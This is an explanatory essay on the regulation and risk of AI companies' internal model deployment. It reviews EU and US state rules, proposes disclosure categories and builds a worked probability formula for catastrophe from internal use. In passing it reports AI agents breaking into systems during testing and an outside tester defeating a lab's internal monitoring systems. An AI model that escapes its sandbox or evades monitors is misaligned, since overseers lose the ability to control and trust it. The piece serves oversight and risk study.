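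Pistillo accepts that the analogy has limits. Some pure science is enormous, like the Large Hadron Collider, and EU data protection law counts applied and privately funded work as scientific research. A new training method might also begin as basic research and end up in every product. A company's lawyers could use all of these points. The argument for coverage is strongest when staff in the EU use a general-purpose agent for everyday work, and much weaker when a company keeps both the model and its output outside the EU.

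The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they are meeting their duties for general-purpose models, deals more directly with automated AI research, listing "capabilities to automate AI research and development" as a source of systemic risk. Signatories must report how a model has been used "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models", and how they plan to develop it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. They must assess risks throughout a model's life and continue developing or using it only if they judge the risks acceptable.

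That is more than the three state laws require, but it matters only if the Act covers the model. Kwon and Casper say the detailed reports are due when a company places a model on the market. For an internal model, regulators would mainly get the company's general framework. But if Pistillo is right about recital 97, using the model in an internal agent counts as placing it on the market, and the detailed report should be due. The Code's signatories also set their own risk tiers and decide what is acceptable, so the Code shares some of the weakness Woodside sees in the state laws.

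Under Article 101 of the Act, fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is up to $600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation in California.

### Three gaps, tested on a model nobody sells

Kwon and Casper find the same weaknesses in the EU rules, the California and New York laws, and the federal bill. Suppose, for example, that a large Californian developer trains a model like Model 2. In March, 20 researchers try it on their own projects. By May, 2,000 employees use it, and it writes much of the company's code and generates training data for the next model. The company never sells it.

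The line between exempt research and regulated deployment is unclear. This model does work for the company, but the company also uses what it learns from that work to improve the model, so it could plausibly call the whole period research. California's law requires the framework to cover the review that comes before staff use a model "extensively", but does not define the word. It could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the output. The company could therefore do its review in March or May and claim to be following the law either way.

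Kwon and Casper discuss two ways to fix this. A law could be based on what the model does, such as whether the company relies on it or whether it can reach sensitive systems. This fits the danger well, but regulators would have to depend on the company's own description. Or a law could limit the total computing power a company uses to run the model. That would be easier to check, though it could miss a dangerous model that runs only a little or cover a harmless one that runs a lot.

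Another gap is that the rules are written as if the model were finished. After the review, the developer in the example trains the model further on its own code, connects it to other agents and lets it launch training runs. Each change may look minor, and the company decides which ones are big enough to matter. Quarterly summaries can also miss a lot. At OpenAI, the amount of text that internal agents processed rose about 22-fold in six months, which at a steady pace is nearly a fivefold increase between one quarterly summary and the next. The EU's Code deals with this better, since it requires an updated report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because the model has new tools, though the company again decides what is material.

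Regulators also know too little. They can't ask about a model they have never heard of, and a withheld model has no customers who might mention it. California has no register of developers, and New York's lists companies but not their models. Both states receive summaries of the company's assessments without the underlying test results, and they can't check the summaries independently. California's law requires a summary of "any assessment", so a company that did a shallow assessment would have little to send.

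Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies submit their trial plans before testing begins. Those regulators keep commercial secrets confidential, so secrecy alone is a poor reason for AI companies to refuse similar oversight.

The developer in the example must publish a framework, follow it and send confidential summaries to California, but California's law doesn't require it to tell the public that the model exists. EU law may also apply if the developer's European staff use the model.

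### Withholding a model also removes outside scrutiny

When a company releases a model, customers complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors compare it with their own. Kwon and Casper argue that withholding the model cuts off all these sources of information. It also removes the public pressure that makes companies fix problems. The company still faces the risks of internal use, but without much of the evidence that might reveal them.

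Some models are still too dangerous to release for outsiders to study, such as one that could help a stranger build a biological weapon. Invited outsiders can provide some of the scrutiny that a release would bring. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Customers could not have done that, because they have no contact with those systems. But Rein needed Anthropic's permission, and a company is least likely to invite outsiders when it has something to hide.

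The loss of public scrutiny also depends on how long the company withholds the model. Pistillo cites METR's finding in early 2026 that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones. With a lead that short, outsiders can soon study a similar model, though usually one with more safeguards. If the lead grew to two years, they would be judging the company's safety from a model its staff had long since stopped using.

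### A proposal for what companies should disclose

Charnock and colleagues try to replace the vague duty to report with specific questions. They define internal deployment by the work a model does rather than by who can use it, so a model counts if it does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's core systems. This includes models that are also on sale, which the definition in *AI Behind Closed Doors* left out.

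| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Main cost to the company | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research; share of internal computing they use | Rivals learn its strategy and may speed up their own research | Publish rough or delayed figures |
| Usage | Which tasks models do; how long they work without a person steering them | Reveals how the company works; may attract criticism | Publish a summary and give details to trusted outsiders |
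| Safeguards | Which monitoring exists; whether staff have tried to fool it | Shows attackers where to look | Send sensitive details through secure channels |
| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; how the company responds to bad behaviour | Exposes weak management | Let outsiders review it confidentially |

Charnock and colleagues concede that these remedies don't remove every drawback. Confidential reporting can protect a company from embarrassment in the press, but not from a regulator that objects to the report. Companies might also look less hard for problems if they had to disclose what they found. And a company that learns its rivals have weaker rules might use that as an excuse to keep its own weak.

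For companies that won't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues choose four priorities:

- the bad behaviours the company watches for, and what it plans to do about them
- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
- which safeguards apply to internal models
- what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how

They want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. They prefer a separate report to a section in a system card, because companies usually publish system cards when they release a model, so a withheld model may never have one.

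The question about human review is probably the most useful of the four. A company that reported a fall in human review from 90% to 40% in a year would show how quickly it was handing its training process over to models. A company could more easily answer the question about safeguards wrongly without realizing it, as Anthropic might have done before it found that its filters were not running on contractors' conversations.

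Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify the reports, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later embarrass them. The risk of embarrassment helps against deliberate lies but not against mistakes the company hasn't noticed, which only an inspection of its systems might find. They leave the question of how much staff time the reports would take for later research, although they expect most of it to go into setting up the first report.

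Regulators could try some of this without a new law. From January 2027, New York's office could add questions like these to its rules for the quarterly summaries, and every large developer that the RAISE Act covers would have to answer them.

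## Recalculate the estimate with internal use included

If a risk estimate fails the substitution test, because the reason behind it no longer holds once "released" becomes "used by anyone", it needs a second term for internal use. For one developer and one model, the full calculation is:

P = d × [r × h + (1 − r) × u × k]

P is the chance of a catastrophe. The other letters stand for:

- d: the chance that the developer builds a dangerous model, meaning one capable of causing a catastrophe
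- r: the chance that the developer releases it
- h: the chance of a catastrophe if it does
- u: the chance that the developer uses the model internally at scale if it withholds it
- k: the chance of a catastrophe from that use

The developer either releases the model or withholds it, so the two products in the brackets cover separate cases and the formula adds them. A release-only estimate keeps only d × r × h, which amounts to assuming that internal use can't cause a catastrophe. Assessors can easily fall into this habit because some of the literature on risk management treats release as the main decision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), for example, describes deployment decisions as "the act of releasing AI systems". An assessor who first calculates the risk at release may never ask how staff have already used the model.

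### A worked example

The numbers here are invented and only show how the arithmetic behaves. Suppose an analyst sees an even chance that a developer builds a dangerous model (d = 0.5), a 2% chance that it would release the model (r = 0.02), and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it did (h = 0.05). The release-only estimate is:

0.5 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05%

The analyst then adds a 90% chance that the company would use the withheld model at scale (u = 0.9) and a 0.5% chance that this would end in catastrophe (k = 0.005):

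0.5 × (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.9 × 0.005) = 0.5 × (0.001 + 0.00441) ≈ 0.0027, or about 0.27%

The estimate is now over five times as high, even though the analyst has kept every original belief and considers internal use ten times safer than release. Internal use adds so much because the analyst trusts the company not to release the model, which puts 98% of the cases in the withheld branch. Trusting the company even more would barely lower the estimate. If r fell to zero, the release-only estimate would also be zero, but the full estimate would still be about 0.23%.

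The estimate doubles when the two products in the brackets are equal:

(1 − r) × u × k = r × h

k = (r × h) / ((1 − r) × u) = 0.001 / 0.882 ≈ 0.0011

That is about 1/44 of h. The estimate at least doubles unless the analyst believes that releasing the model is more than 44 times as dangerous as using it internally. If r is 1%, the ratio has to exceed 89. The break-even point doesn't depend on d, so two people can agree on it even if they disagree about whether anyone will build a dangerous model.

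| k | How many times more dangerous release is | Full estimate | Compared with release-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 500 | 0.054% | 9% higher |
| 0.0011 | 44 | 0.1% | Double |
| 0.005 | 10 | 0.27% | 5.4 times |
| 0.05 | 1 | 2.3% | 45 times |

In the top row, by contrast, k is 0.0001. An analyst with good reason to use that value can almost ignore internal use, because the release-only estimate was close enough. A low estimate is therefore compatible with the formula, but anyone who gives one has to defend a value of k.

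### What evidence there is for u and k

The evidence on u is fairly good. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), companies typically use their most capable systems internally for weeks or months before public release. But u concerns dangerous models that the company has held back, and the evidence on those is mixed. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview and Model 2 heavily, but Anthropic did not expect to use Model 1 widely, and OpenAI deactivated the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A value of 0.9 may therefore suit a model withheld for its skills better than one whose behaviour alarmed its developer.

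An error in u matters less than an error in k, because u can't exceed 1, whereas k could be off by a factor of 100. At u = 0.5, the example still gives 0.17%, more than three times the release-only figure.

Nobody has seen internal use cause a catastrophe, so there are no past cases from which to estimate a frequency. The closest substitute comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). After disclosing three break-ins in July, the company found a fourth that its first search had missed, which dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million records, mostly from tests and training. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

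Four incidents in 481 million records is about one in 120 million, but using that number for k would be a mistake. Most of the records showed no sign of internet access, few of them appear to describe ordinary staff work, and the models were weaker than the dangerous model the formula assumes. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal raises a similar problem with counting deaths caused by AI. The trend in those deaths would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe today's technology, and people are worried about later systems.

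Developers rate their own models' risks in words rather than numbers. If a reader takes Anthropic's "low" for misalignment to mean one in 10,000 and uses that as k, the estimate in the example rises by 9%. If "low" means one in 100, it rises almost tenfold. The rating is also a poor match for k, because it covers the models Anthropic had in July 2026 and already allows for the chance that they weren't dangerous. It corresponds more closely to d × u × k, so multiplying it by d again would understate the risk.

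Anthropic's August report offers a more useful clue. In it, Anthropic considered misalignment more dangerous in internal use than in outside use, whereas the worked example made internal use ten times safer. Misuse by strangers makes outside use more dangerous, and h has to include both kinds of harm. Still, anyone who claims release is 44 times as dangerous needs to explain why misalignment would do so little damage inside the company.

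Outside checks on k have been limited. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". They could test the reasoning but couldn't inspect the monitoring it depends on. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

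Even the developer is uncertain about k. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that in October Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its monitoring doesn't cover every internal deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour. Companies list risks generously in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, but this warning is specific, and a low k depends mostly on that monitoring.

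### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each model separately, but staff can use one withheld model to build the next, which raises d for the successor. If d rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the successor's risk in the example would be about 0.32%, and the chance that at least one of the two models caused a catastrophe would be about 0.59%. Faster research also means more models in the period an estimate covers.

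METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) makes this omission look more serious. METR had extensive non-public data this time and agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold of a doubled research pace, contrary to Anthropic's conclusion.

Risks from several developers also add up. If five companies each carried an independent risk of 0.27%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1.3%. Shared causes would lower that chance, because the catastrophes would tend to coincide. One less careful rival could carry more risk than all five combined. With r at 0.5 and the other inputs unchanged, its risk would be about 1.4%, and no promise by the other companies would reduce it.

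The formula also begins too late, because it omits harm during training and testing, the stage at which all four of Anthropic's break-ins happened. A fuller version adds t, the chance of a catastrophe without either release or large-scale internal use:

P = d × [t + r × h + (1 − r) × u × k]

If t were 0.001, it would add 0.05 percentage points, as much as the whole release-only estimate. The term t should include theft of a model's weights after the company has withheld the model and stopped using it, since the original formula gives that case a risk of zero.

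Finally, staff keep using a model after its release, so h has to cover harm by the company's own copies as well as harm by customers. If h covers only harm by customers, the calculation leaves out internal use whenever the company releases a model.

### Errors to look for

An analyst may treat a limited release as no release. A value of r near zero is a sign of this mistake if outsiders are already using the model, as when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 organisations. The estimate needs a separate branch for limited release. With made-up chances of 30% for limited release and 1% for catastrophe if it happens, that branch adds 0.15 percentage points to the example, three times the release-only estimate.

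Another error is to treat a company's pledge as a probability. An r or u of exactly zero, supported only by a company statement, is a sign of this error. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". A developer could truthfully say that whether its chance of releasing a dangerous model was 1% or 40%.

The company's past conduct is a better guide, although it needs weighing. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, including that it abandoned its commitment to stop unilaterally and that its supplementary compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei answered with his own list, which included delaying Mythos, and Mowshowitz accepts that the choices on Mythos came at substantial cost. Both lists are evidence about r and u, and neither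 justifies setting either to zero.

Using the same scenario to justify two inputs is double-counting. For example, an analyst might raise r because theft amounts to an accidental release, then raise k because someone could steal the weights. Adding an internal-use term to an estimate that already has one is a more serious error. The formula corrects only estimates that depend on release. Carlsmith's 5% estimate already covers much of the danger from internal use, so adding u × k would count that danger twice.

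The last common error is to treat guesses as precise, for example by reporting a figure such as 0.2705% or by confidently ranking two risks that would swap places if one input doubled. Averages can also mislead. If the analyst considers k equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001 or 0.01, the average of the three resulting estimates is 0.21%, but the middle one is 0.09%. The average is the better guide to expected harm, while the middle value is the better guide to what will probably turn out to be true. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calculates a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but argues that a single average misleads when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. A range shows this uncertainty better. In the example, the estimate ranges from 0.05% to 2.3% for k between 0.0001 and 0.05.

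### The case against such probabilities

Someone could accept this arithmetic and still object to basing policy on the result. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none of them works for extinction caused by AI.

Car insurers estimate risk by counting similar past events, but no past event is similar enough here. Physicists can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact from theory, because they know how the size of an impact relates to its frequency and can extrapolate from thousands of small ones. Nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and governance. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts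 put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it very close to zero.

A realistic track record also couldn't show whether 0.05% or 0.27% deserves more trust, because both are below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. Telling them apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

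They suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to become AI researchers or forecasters, and some scoring rules set an unlimited penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens. They also object to how people use the estimates. Even a 1% chance of billions of deaths can seem to justify almost any restriction, and they think a government shouldn't limit people's freedom based on a guess.

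Much of this criticism is convincing, but it applies to low estimates too. In a comment at AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, Aryeh Englander asked whether the uncertainty applies in both directions. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on a low estimate, because they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions and recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. But anyone who says the risk is near zero because no company would release a dangerous model does rely on one, and has no better way to calculate it.

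*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the practice more generally. It argues that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can track whose predictions about AI come true. This works for events that happen often enough for the predictions to be scored. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, and accept that companies and other private decision-makers may benefit from forecasts of catastrophe too.

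The calculation is still useful for comparing assumptions and testing whether a particular decision depends on them. A commenter on AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter, who was researching such methods for a PhD, suggested settling the decision threshold first, because people care about these probabilities only in relation to specific decisions. Suppose a charity would pay for research on monitoring internal agents only if the risk were above 0.1%. With the example's other inputs, the release-only estimate is below that threshold, but the full estimate exceeds it once k passes 0.0011. The charity therefore only needs to judge whether k is probably above or below 0.0011.

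If the evidence can't settle even that, the charity knows to investigate k. It could commission forecasts of relevant events that people can check within a year, such as whether a developer will disclose another break-in by one of its internal agents, or whether outside testers will get harmful actions past a company's monitors.
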